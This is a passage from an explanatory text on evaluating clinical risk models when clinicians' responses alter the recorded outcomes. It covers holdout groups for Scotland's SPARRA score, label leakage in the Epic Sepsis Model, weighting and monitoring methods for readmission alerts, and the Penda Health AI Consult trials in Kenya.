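A more lasting remedy is a holdout group, here a random sample of patients whose doctors don't see their scores. These patients receive ordinary care, and their outcomes show the risk without the score. In the example, 40% of them are admitted, so a model fitted to their records predicts a 40% risk, however many times the developers update it.

The same group permits a fair comparison of versions. Suppose the population also contains an equal number of patients with a 20% risk, whom the doctor never treats. The first model ranks the 40% patients above them, which is correct. The second model has learned 15% for the first kind and 20% for the second, so it ranks them the wrong way round. Their AUROCs depend on whose outcomes the developers use:

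| | Patients whose doctor saw the first model's scores | Holdout patients |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Second model | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The developers can calculate both scores for the holdout patients after the year ends, when it is too late for anyone to act on the scores. They need to test the models on different holdout patients from those used for fitting.

Comparing admissions in the holdout group with those among other patients also shows the total effect of using a score, but not which of two versions prevents more admissions. Finding that out would require randomly assigning patients or practices to one version or the other.

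Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn against treating patients who had a score but received no treatment as a ready-made holdout group. Doctors choose whom to treat partly based on things the records omit. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and a score of 40%, but 50 look frail and have a 60% risk of admission, while the other 50 look well and have a 20% risk. If the doctor treats the frail ones, the untreated patients have an admission rate of 20%, and a model fitted to them would halve the estimate for all 100 patients.

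The fifth of Scots without a SPARRA score are not a suitable substitute either, because many of them have had little contact with the health service. In the version 4 data, 3.4% of the cases that the team left out had an admission or died within the year, compared with 8.9% of those it kept. Statistical corrections, discussed in the next case, require good records of who received treatment and why.

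A random holdout group can still fail if doctors learn from the scores. A GP who notices that certain prescriptions go with high scores may start to watch for them in every patient. Assigning whole practices to the holdout group would prevent some of this.

### How large the group should be

A larger holdout group gives a more accurate model but leaves more people without its benefits. For a population of N with n people held out, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

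ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average loss per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average loss per patient whose score comes from a model fitted to n holdout patients. Loss can be measured in admissions, deaths or money. If more data always improve the model but with diminishing returns, and a good enough model is better than none, the best holdout size lies between no patients and all of them.

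In an invented example, 10% of a million patients would be admitted without a score and 9% with a perfect one. With a score from a model fitted to n patients, the admission rate is 9% plus 10/n. The table shows how many more admissions there would be than if a perfect score were used for everyone.

| Holdout patients | Excess in the holdout group | Excess from the model's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
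| 10,000 | 100 | 990 | 1,090 |
| 31,600 | 316 | 306 | 622 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |

The best holdout set is about 3% of the population. Under this formula, the number of holdout patients needed grows roughly with the square root of N, so a country four times as large would need twice as many. Estimating k₂(n) is the hard part in practice, because it requires knowing how patients would fare under models that nobody has used yet.

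Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that the total cost of using holdout groups can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size, if larger populations get more frequent updates. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the cost. With naive updates or none, the cost grows at least in proportion to N, so it would be at least eight times as high.

The proof assumes that the link between features and risk keeps drifting for reasons unrelated to the model. The evidence of such drift in SPARRA is weak. The version 4 team fitted a trial model to data from 2014 and found no significant decline in its performance up to 2017. On that evidence, Scotland could update the score rarely and would need a holdout group only in the period before each update. But the test ended before the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed who goes to hospital and why.

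### The ethics of withholding a score

A holdout group denies some people a potentially useful warning so that others can have better ones later. The obvious objection is that a doctor should use all the available information for the patient being treated. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss this objection in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Three of the five authors also worked on version 4.

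They concede that this case lacks clinical equipoise, the usual justification for a randomized trial. Equipoise means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better, and here everyone expects an accurate score to help. Asking for consent would not solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model fitted to them could be wrong for everyone else. Without consent, patients may reasonably assume that their doctor has a score, and learning that the doctor does not could damage their trust.

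Their main reply is that every alternative also harms someone. Without updates, a score becomes less accurate for everyone as medicine and the population change. Naive updates underestimate the risk of the patients whom the old score helped. Patients in the holdout group still have access to every treatment and to their doctor's judgment.

This reply is stronger for some models than for others. An emergency admission within a year is seldom an immediate danger, and the SPARRA score is one of many things a GP considers. Chislett and colleagues therefore think a holdout group could be acceptable for SPARRA, even without individual consent. They contrast it with the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. A patient could die within hours if an alert is missing, and the patients are too ill to give proper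 consent. They reject a holdout group for that model, although errors in an updated version would also do more harm there.

Chislett and colleagues' argument about equipoise is less convincing. They reason that either a score is known to help patients, so withholding it does harm, or it is not, so there is no reason to use it. But health services often adopt scores because they are accurate, before anyone has measured whether patients do better. The version 4 study measures accuracy and only projects how many admissions GPs might prevent. Until the score's effect on patients is known, a random holdout group is much easier to justify, because it would also show whether the score helps. Chislett and colleagues themselves mention a stepped-wedge trial in Wales that measured the effects of introducing a similar score in general practice.

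They also discuss holding out whole hospitals or areas. Everyone in the same place would then receive the same care, but patients' care would depend on where they live.

### Whether version 4 is in use

Deployment of version 4 has taken longer than expected. In October 2024, Villegas reported in the magazine *Holyrood* (*Scottish researchers develop AI-powered tool to break ground in predictive care*) that Public Health Scotland would soon start promoting version 4 to health professionals. Thoma and colleagues expected national deployment by the end of 2024. But in April 2026 the developers' project page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, still described deployment as coming soon. The page also described version 4 as replacing version 3 and did not mention giving GPs the higher of the two scores.

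There seems to be no published evaluation of version 4 in use. If Public Health Scotland has not yet released it everywhere, it could give the new scores to a random half of GP practices first and compare their admissions with those of the other half. A small random group of practices that received neither version's scores would also provide data for version 5 that is unaffected by actions taken on the scores.

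## Hospital sepsis and readmission alerts: accuracy after clinicians respond

In Scotland, a GP who acts on a risk score may prevent the admission it predicted. A clinician who responds to a sepsis alert may also prevent harm, but their orders help determine whether the patient counts as having sepsis in the records.

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the patient-record software that Epic sells to hospitals. It repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 health care organizations were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 still used version 1.

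### Labels that depend on clinicians' orders

Doctors still debate how to define sepsis, so researchers usually infer it from patient records. Under a common definition, Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if clinicians had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient who received neither could not count as a case, even if severely ill.

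An alert can therefore prompt the tests and treatment that cause it to be counted as correct. Suppose 100 patients with worsening organ function trigger an alert, and clinicians would have ordered cultures and antibiotics for 20 of them anyway. If the alert has no influence, 20% of the flagged patients count as sepsis cases. If it leads clinicians to test and treat another 20, the figure rises to 40%, although the model predicts no better than before. An alert can also lower the figure if it leads to early antibiotics that prevent the organ damage needed for a patient to count as a case.

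Orders also affect the model's inputs. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured its effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using version 1's scores from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. Their main metric was AUROC, the ranking measure from the Scottish case, on which guessing scores 0.5. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated the measurement with earlier cutoffs.

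| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The University of Michigan news release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives the first three AUROCs as 87%, 62% and 53%. Readers could easily mistake these percentages for the share of cases the model caught, which was lower.

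In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria. An alert that follows such an order gives them little new information. In two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that version 1's alerts came a median of 0 minutes before sepsis onset.

Leakage explains only part of the drop, because the model also has less data early in a stay. Records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time patients met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. When they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while version 1's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison,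 about 0.09 of version 1's 0.15 drop may come from having to predict earlier, and the other 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians' suspicions.

The official onset time may be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore warn staff several hours before the official onset time and still be later than these clinicians would have started treatment.

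Epic responded to the Michigan results by telling Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model. The way sepsis cases are labelled can distort that evidence too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) discuss a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes, in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. They warn that staff who were more alert to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment didn't improve.

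### Version 2 on the same patients as version 1

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems, beginning when each system switched to version 2. Both versions scored the same patients, and the researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria throughout. The ranges below cover the four systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
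|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every system. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to depend much less than version 1 on clinicians having already acted.

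Differences between patients or seasons cannot explain the gap, because both AUROCs use data from the period when version 2 was deployed. In the earlier notation, the study compares r(version 1, version 2) with r(version 2, version 2), with AUROC in place of a rate. During that period version 2 sent alerts, while version 1 ran in shadow mode, so the hospitals recorded its scores without showing them to anyone. Only version 2 could prompt the orders that make a patient count as a sepsis case, so its alerts could affect the labels used in the comparison.

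Dropping predictions made after the first order does not remove this advantage. An alert that prompts an order comes before it, so that prediction stays in the analysis and counts as an early success.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give two reasons to think it was small. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, and version 1 had already been sending alerts within the same workflow. These points are somewhat reassuring, but the share could stay steady even if different patients got the label, because version 1 may have prompted orders for some patients before the switch and version 2 for others afterwards. Running both versions on encounters from before the switch would give version 1 the advantage instead. If version 2 still did better on those encounters, and Epic and the hospitals had not used them to train it, its own alerts could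 not explain the lead.

The comparison also favors version 2 in other ways. Each health system had tuned it on local records, whereas version 1's coefficients were fixed. Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. They applied this exclusion to both versions. It removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, including cases that version 1 could have scored.

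Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 in shadow mode at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and analyzed 198,494 encounters from 2024. Nobody saw the scores, so version 2 could not have influenced the labels. Its AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, well within the range that Wong and colleagues found. Dutta and colleagues did not test version 1, so the result does not measure improvement over it. AUROC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, but it did not fall for those made before culture or antibiotic orders. Version 2 may therefore still benefit somewhat from clinicians' early suspicions.

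### Why published scores are a poor release comparison

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions under three definitions of sepsis. As in the Scottish case, AUPRC gives more weight to the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
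| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The choice of sepsis definition changes AUROC by 0.09, as much as many model updates might. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC and Sepsis-3 the highest AUPRC, partly because AUPRC depends on how common the condition is.

Measured accuracy can depend even more on whether an evaluation scores whole hospitalizations or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospitalizations in which version 2 ran in shadow mode without local tuning. Scoring each hospitalization once, by its highest relevant prediction, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Checking every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours gave 0.62. Many hospitals mute further alerts for eight hours after each one, and simulating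 this lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

The first method overstates accuracy for two reasons. For patients who developed sepsis, it used only the eight hours before onset, so it did not count earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to reach a high score. Hourly scoring avoids these problems, but its results depend on the chosen time windows.

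Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer or multiple health conditions were more common. A version tested mostly at specialist centers could therefore look worse than an identical one tested at community hospitals.

Whether version 2 appears to improve on version 1 depends on which published figures are compared. Comparing version 1's 0.62 at Michigan with version 2's 0.62 in the hourly analysis suggests no progress, while comparing version 1's 0.47 before treatment with version 2's best score of 0.92 suggests an enormous gain. Evaluators can disagree in this way even when they are honest. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, who co-authored an earlier Michigan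 study that found an AUROC of 0.63 for version 1, said Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

Running both versions in shadow mode on the same patients, without sending alerts, would give the cleanest comparison. Wong and colleagues considered this ideal but infeasible because the hospitals relied on the alerts. A hospital could instead randomly choose which version sends alerts for each patient while recording both scores. Each version would have the labeling advantage in one group, and comparing the groups' results would show how much that advantage mattered.

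### A readmission alert that prevents returns

An unplanned return to hospital is easier to record than sepsis, but treatment can prevent it. A hypothetical alert flags patients who are likely to return within 30 days of discharge, and staff respond by booking follow-up appointments, which halve a patient's risk. The first version flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would return without follow-up, and the clinic has room for only 80 of the 100, chosen at random. Later, a better version flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return without follow-up, and an expanded clinic sees all 100.

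| | First version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Would return without follow-up | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Returns among patients with follow-up | 20 of 80 | 30 of 100 |
| Returns among patients without follow-up | 10 of 20 | No such patients |
| Apparent accuracy | 30% | 30% |

A before-and-after comparison shows no improvement, because the extra follow-up hides the better predictions. The quantity of interest is the share of flagged patients who would return without follow-up. Inverse propensity weighting estimates it by letting each untreated patient stand for similar patients who received treatment. If n is the number of flagged patients, the estimate is

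(1/n) Σ Yᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum covers flagged patients without follow-up. Yᵢ is 1 if patient i returned and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability, given the patient's records, of receiving no follow-up. For the first version, every p is 0.2, so each untreated patient stands for five. The 10 returns become 10 / 0.2 = 50, which gives the correct 50%.

In this example, the analyst could have used the return rate among the 20 untreated patients without weighting, because the clinic chose whom to treat at random. Weighting is more useful when staff favor patients at higher risk. Suppose an alert flags 200 patients, 100 with a 70% risk of returning and 100 with a 30% risk, and staff follow up 90 of the higher-risk patients and 50 of the lower-risk patients.

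| | Untreated patients | Returns among them | Probability of no follow-up | Weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% risk | 10 | 7 | 0.1 | 70 |
| 30% risk | 50 | 15 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 22 | – | 100 |

The raw return rate among untreated patients is 37% (22 of 60). Weighting recovers the true rate of 50% (100 of 200).

The method needs two assumptions. The first is positivity, which requires every kind of flagged patient to have some chance of going untreated. The better version in the earlier example violates it, because p is zero for everyone and there are no untreated patients to weight. A p close to zero also makes the estimate imprecise. If the clinic followed up a random 98 of the 100 patients, each of the other two would represent 50 patients, and the estimate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

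The second assumption is that staff have no unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome. The doctor in the earlier example violated it by treating the 50 patients out of 100 who looked frail. All 100 had identical records, so an analyst would give everyone a p of 0.5, and weighting would still put the risk at 20% instead of 40%. Checking the records alone cannot rule out such reasons.

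The hospital can still compare the versions using records from the first version's time. The better version can score those patients, and the analyst can apply the weights to everyone it would have flagged, since some of them went without follow-up. This gives a fixed-input comparison on old data. To get evidence from the new period, the hospital would have to leave some randomly chosen flagged patients without follow-up, much like the holdout groups proposed for Scotland.

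### Monitoring an alert while clinicians use it

Hospitals also need to notice when a deployed model deteriorates. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, use a readmission model to compare ways of doing this. They consider three criteria:

1. The model's positive and negative predictions are correct often enough on average. For a positive prediction, this is the share of flagged patients who return.
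2. They are also correct often enough within each of several chosen groups of patients.
3. The predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks for any kind of patient, beyond a small tolerance.

A hospital can check each criterion with ordinary records, where clinicians choose the treatment, or with data from patients whose follow-up it randomizes. This gives six procedures, all based on a cumulative-sum alarm. In a simplified form for flagged patients without follow-up, the alarm tracks

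C(t) = max over s of Σ (c − Yᵢ / pᵢ), summed from flagged patient s to flagged patient t.

Here c is the lowest acceptable accuracy, and Yᵢ / pᵢ counts as zero for patients who received follow-up. The terms are negative on average while accuracy is above c. If accuracy falls below c, the sum rises until it crosses a limit and sets off the alarm, because the terms are then positive on average. Taking the highest sum over all starting points prevents years of good results from offsetting a recent decline.

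Without the weights, the alarm can go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose the hospital in the 200-patient example requires at least 45% accuracy. The true accuracy is 50%, but an uncorrected monitor of untreated patients measures 37%, so its sum rises steadily. For negative predictions, the bias tends to make accuracy look better than it is, which can delay a warning.

Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of sudden deterioration, varying the size of the change, the patients it affected, and whether it concerned outcomes with or without follow-up. The uncorrected monitor gave the fastest alarm when the change affected everyone, but it was among the slowest in other cases. It was fast in the first case partly because the accuracy it measured had already dropped when clinicians began using the model.

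Randomizing treatment sped up detection when the deterioration was among patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the deterioration was among those without. Clinicians left more patients untreated than the randomized design did, so ordinary records contained more evidence about them. Randomization also made the weights less extreme, which helped the first two criteria more than the third.

Of the corrected methods, the third criterion consistently detected a decline best. It uses a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without follow-up, then compares the outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. It therefore needs no weights and does not require positivity to avoid false alarms. Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice with ordinary records, but an alarm is harder to interpret and may reflect a small group for whom the model was never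 accurate. The simulations assumed that clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for treatment.

This criterion is less useful for comparing model versions. Suppose the better version correctly predicts that the patients it flags have an average readmission risk of 60% without follow-up and 30% with it. If all of them get follow-up and 30% are readmitted, that confirms the 30% prediction but provides no evidence for the 60% prediction.

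A companion paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), shows that hospitals can sometimes monitor only untreated patients. They need to check whether patients with a given predicted risk continue to have the same outcomes, instead of tracking average accuracy. The method works if clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for treatment, or if the bias from such reasons stays constant. For example, if untreated patients with a given score always return to the hospital 10 percentage points less often than similar patients would in general, a change in their return rate still indicates a real change in risk.

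Clinicians' responses to alerts are most likely to change when a new version is released, because they may trust it more or less than the old one. High trust can also hide a decline in the model's performance. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the monitoring alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians, because few of the affected patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the model deteriorated as much for low-risk patients.

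### Testing whether predictions alter outcomes

These corrections would be unnecessary if clinicians' responses had no effect on the recorded outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) formalized a way to test for such an effect before deploying a model. The method randomly assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 and records the outcome. It then compares the two groups' outcomes using a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between proportions. A significant difference is evidence that the predictions affect outcomes.

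If a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

Suppose patients labeled low risk receive no follow-up and 50% return, while 80% of those labeled high risk receive it and 30% return. The formula gives about 46 patients per group. If the return rates were 10% and 9%, it would give about 6,600. Both numbers are optimistic because the formula gives the size at which an average result just reaches significance, and a test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. The usual target, an 80% chance of detection, requires roughly twice as many patients.

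Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial effects of this kind to six public datasets, and the test usually detected strong effects but missed weak ones. They call the settings where the available sample is too small "regions of indistinguishability". They also rebuilt, from its published description, an older method that tests for a change in the share of true cases a model catches after deployment. It gave less consistent results and used about ten times as much data. Because it compares data from before and after deployment, unrelated changes in the data can also distort its results.

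The real-data test used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed recommended items on the left, center or right of a page. It compared left with right, treating position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position made a significant difference in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny and was detected in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. This shows that small effects are hard to detect, but it is weak evidence about predictions because an item's position does not predict anything.

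The basic test also compares only overall rates, which may be equal even when an alert helps some patients and harms as many others. A negative result therefore cannot prove that a hospital can safely use uncorrected records.

Random sepsis predictions would be dangerous if clinicians relied on them, since a false "low risk" could delay treatment. A safer design would keep the real score and randomize whether staff see it, where ordinary care is an acceptable alternative. A higher recorded sepsis rate among patients with visible scores would still be ambiguous under Sepsis-3, because the alerts may simply have led clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics. The hospital would also need to compare deaths or days in intensive care, which depend less on those orders.

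## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: from better records to patient outcomes

Clinicians' orders partly determine whether a sepsis alert counts as correct. AI Consult, a tool used in a chain of Kenyan clinics, affects the evidence even more directly, because it helps clinicians write the notes that reviewers later use to judge their care.

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, removes the patient's identity from the officer's notes and sends them to an OpenAI language model. The model returns green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but makes every decision. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*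 (2026), one officer describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

### Why version 1 and version 2 are hard to compare

The first version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, such as a short summary of advice or a management plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use grew from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. Uptake varied widely between clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported that by September uptake exceeded 60% in seven of the 16. Clinicians were more likely to ask for advice when a case seemed complex.

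Penda introduced version 2 in early 2025. It runs automatically during every visit and added the three colors. The instructions also changed, and the model may have changed too. Accounts of version 1 mention both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while version 2 started with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

A comparison of the two versions would therefore mix the effects of the model, the interface and the uptake. Suppose 400 of 1,000 visits are complex and 600 are simple, and clinicians without help make errors in 30% of the complex visits and 10% of the simple ones. Both versions give identical advice, which halves the error rate wherever clinicians see it. Clinicians request version 1 in 300 complex visits and 100 simple ones, and 12.5% of those 400 visits still contain an error. Version 2 runs in all 1,000 visits, and 9% contain an error. Version 2 looks better on this measure only because a larger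 share of its visits are simple. Across all 1,000 visits, the error rate is 13% with version 1 and 9% with version 2, a real benefit to patients that comes entirely from higher uptake.

The published safety figures also don't show whether version 2 is safer or more persuasive than version 1, because the two reviews covered different kinds of advice and used different rating scales. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 responses from version 1, all long answers that clinicians had requested. They found harmful advice in 7.8% of the responses, and clinicians changed nothing in their notes after 62% of them. A later review covered 1,000 red alerts from version 2, which were warnings of serious problems that clinicians had to acknowledge. Experts rated 4.2% of the advice as unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians disregarded 23% of it.

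Penda could measure the effect of changing the model and instructions alone by running both versions on the same saved notes. To measure the effect of the interface alone, it could give one group of clinicians the new model behind the old button and another group the same model running automatically.

### The 2025 study: a random half of clinicians

When Penda introduced version 2, it gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. It randomized within clinics because different clinics serve different kinds of patients. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) summarizes the results from 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between January 30 and mid-April. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it.

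For clinicians without access, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, so Penda could count alerts in both groups.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They scored the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 models then graded the notes using the same instructions. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with AI Consult.

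| | Physicians, first month | Physicians, main period | GPT-4.1, main period | o3, main period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The headline results are that physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main period, which began on March 1. These are relative reductions. The share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%.

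The AI graders' ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did, especially for history and treatment. The difference may reflect real improvements that the physicians missed. Physicians agreed only modestly with each other, and somewhat more with the AI graders. But AI Consult and the graders are all OpenAI models, and clinicians had revised their notes in response to AI Consult. The graders may have rated the notes higher for that reason, as the researchers acknowledge, which makes the physicians' ratings the safer estimate.

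In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians often ignored red alerts. Penda then began coaching them. Colleagues explained the tool, managers praised those who used it well, and each clinician with access learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers' rates.

Coaching may explain much of the later improvement, but the study cannot isolate its effect. During the first month, Penda also rewrote the tool's instructions and fixed a delay in its alerts, and clinicians had more time to get used to the tool. It is also uncertain whether the effect grew. A rough test of the increase from 4.3% to 12.7% gives a p-value of about 0.07, and the evidence of an increase is weaker for diagnosis.

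The 13% is an estimate of the combined effect of AI Consult and coaching, because clinicians in the comparison group had neither the tool nor feedback on their own red alerts. The study could have used shadow mode to give them that feedback. A clinic that installs the same software without coaching might get a result closer to that of the first month.

### What shadow mode revealed about learning

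Penda tracked how often visits "started red" and how often they were "left in red." A visit started red if the tool's first response on any part of the notes was red, and it was left in red if the last response on any part was still red.

| | With AI Consult | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Started red | 45% at first, 35% at the end | 45–50% throughout |
| Left in red | 35–40% at first, 20% at the end | About 40% at the end |

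The fall in visits left in red shows that clinicians increasingly acted on the alerts. Fewer visits also started red. That rating reflects what clinicians wrote before the tool had commented, so they seem to have learned to avoid problems it would have flagged.

Without the shadow-mode figures, the 10-point fall would be only a before-and-after difference. Patients might have had simpler illnesses in April than in February, or Penda's changes to the instructions might have made the tool less strict. Either would have lowered the rate in both groups, but the rate in shadow mode stayed at 45–50%, so neither is likely to explain the fall.

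An early alert about the history could also have improved the diagnosis the clinician entered later in the same visit, lowering the started-red rate without any lasting learning. The researchers checked this by looking at the history alone and found a similar decline.

What the clinicians learned is less clear. Some may have started asking patients better questions, while others may have learned which details to type to avoid a red alert. The figures also come from clinicians who expected the tool to check their work. Penda could switch a random half of these clinicians to shadow mode for a few weeks and have physicians rate their notes. The ratings would measure how much the clinicians had retained, much as outages did for the customer-support agents, and could also reveal any loss of skill.

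### A model's own alerts as a yardstick

The started-red and left-in-red rates depend on the model's own judgment, so they are useful only if that judgment is sound. The physicians' ratings provide a check. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colors also tracked errors in history and diagnosis, but not in tests, where the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

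Even a good yardstick fails when a new version changes it. Suppose Penda replaces version 2 with a version 3 that gives fewer red alerts on the same notes. These invented figures are for visits that start red:

| | Notes from version 2's time | Notes from version 3's time |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 judges | 35% | 30% |
| Version 3 judges | 25% | 21% |

The live rate falls from 35% to 21%, but the notes improved by only 4 or 5 points when judged by either version alone. The rest of the fall comes from the more lenient judge. Penda can avoid mistaking the whole fall for better care by saving the notes and running one version on both sets.

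A fixed judge can still be biased if clinicians have been working with it. Those who spent months with version 2 have learned what it flags, so version 2 may rate their notes too favorably. Version 3 may have the same bias toward notes written while it was in use. Independent physicians therefore need to rate a sample of notes from both periods.

### The 2026 trial: patients as well as notes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether version 2 helped patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025, and the analysis included 9,347 of them.

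The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures. Neither group knew whether the clinician had used AI Consult.

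The notes clearly improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds ratio for an appropriate diagnosis was 1.74 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36), and results were similar for the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With an odds ratio of 1.74, a 60% chance of an appropriate diagnosis would rise to about 72%.

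Treatment failure did not clearly fall. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favors the tool, but its 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with both a large reduction in failures and a slight increase. There were 14 hospitalizations or deaths with the tool and 17 without it, too few to establish a difference or to rule out rare harm.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted ratio implies a smaller fall, from 2.0% to about 1.5%. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering, a standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting a fall of that size would take some 32,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000. The paper puts the number at more than 100,000 for rare events such as hospitalization and death.

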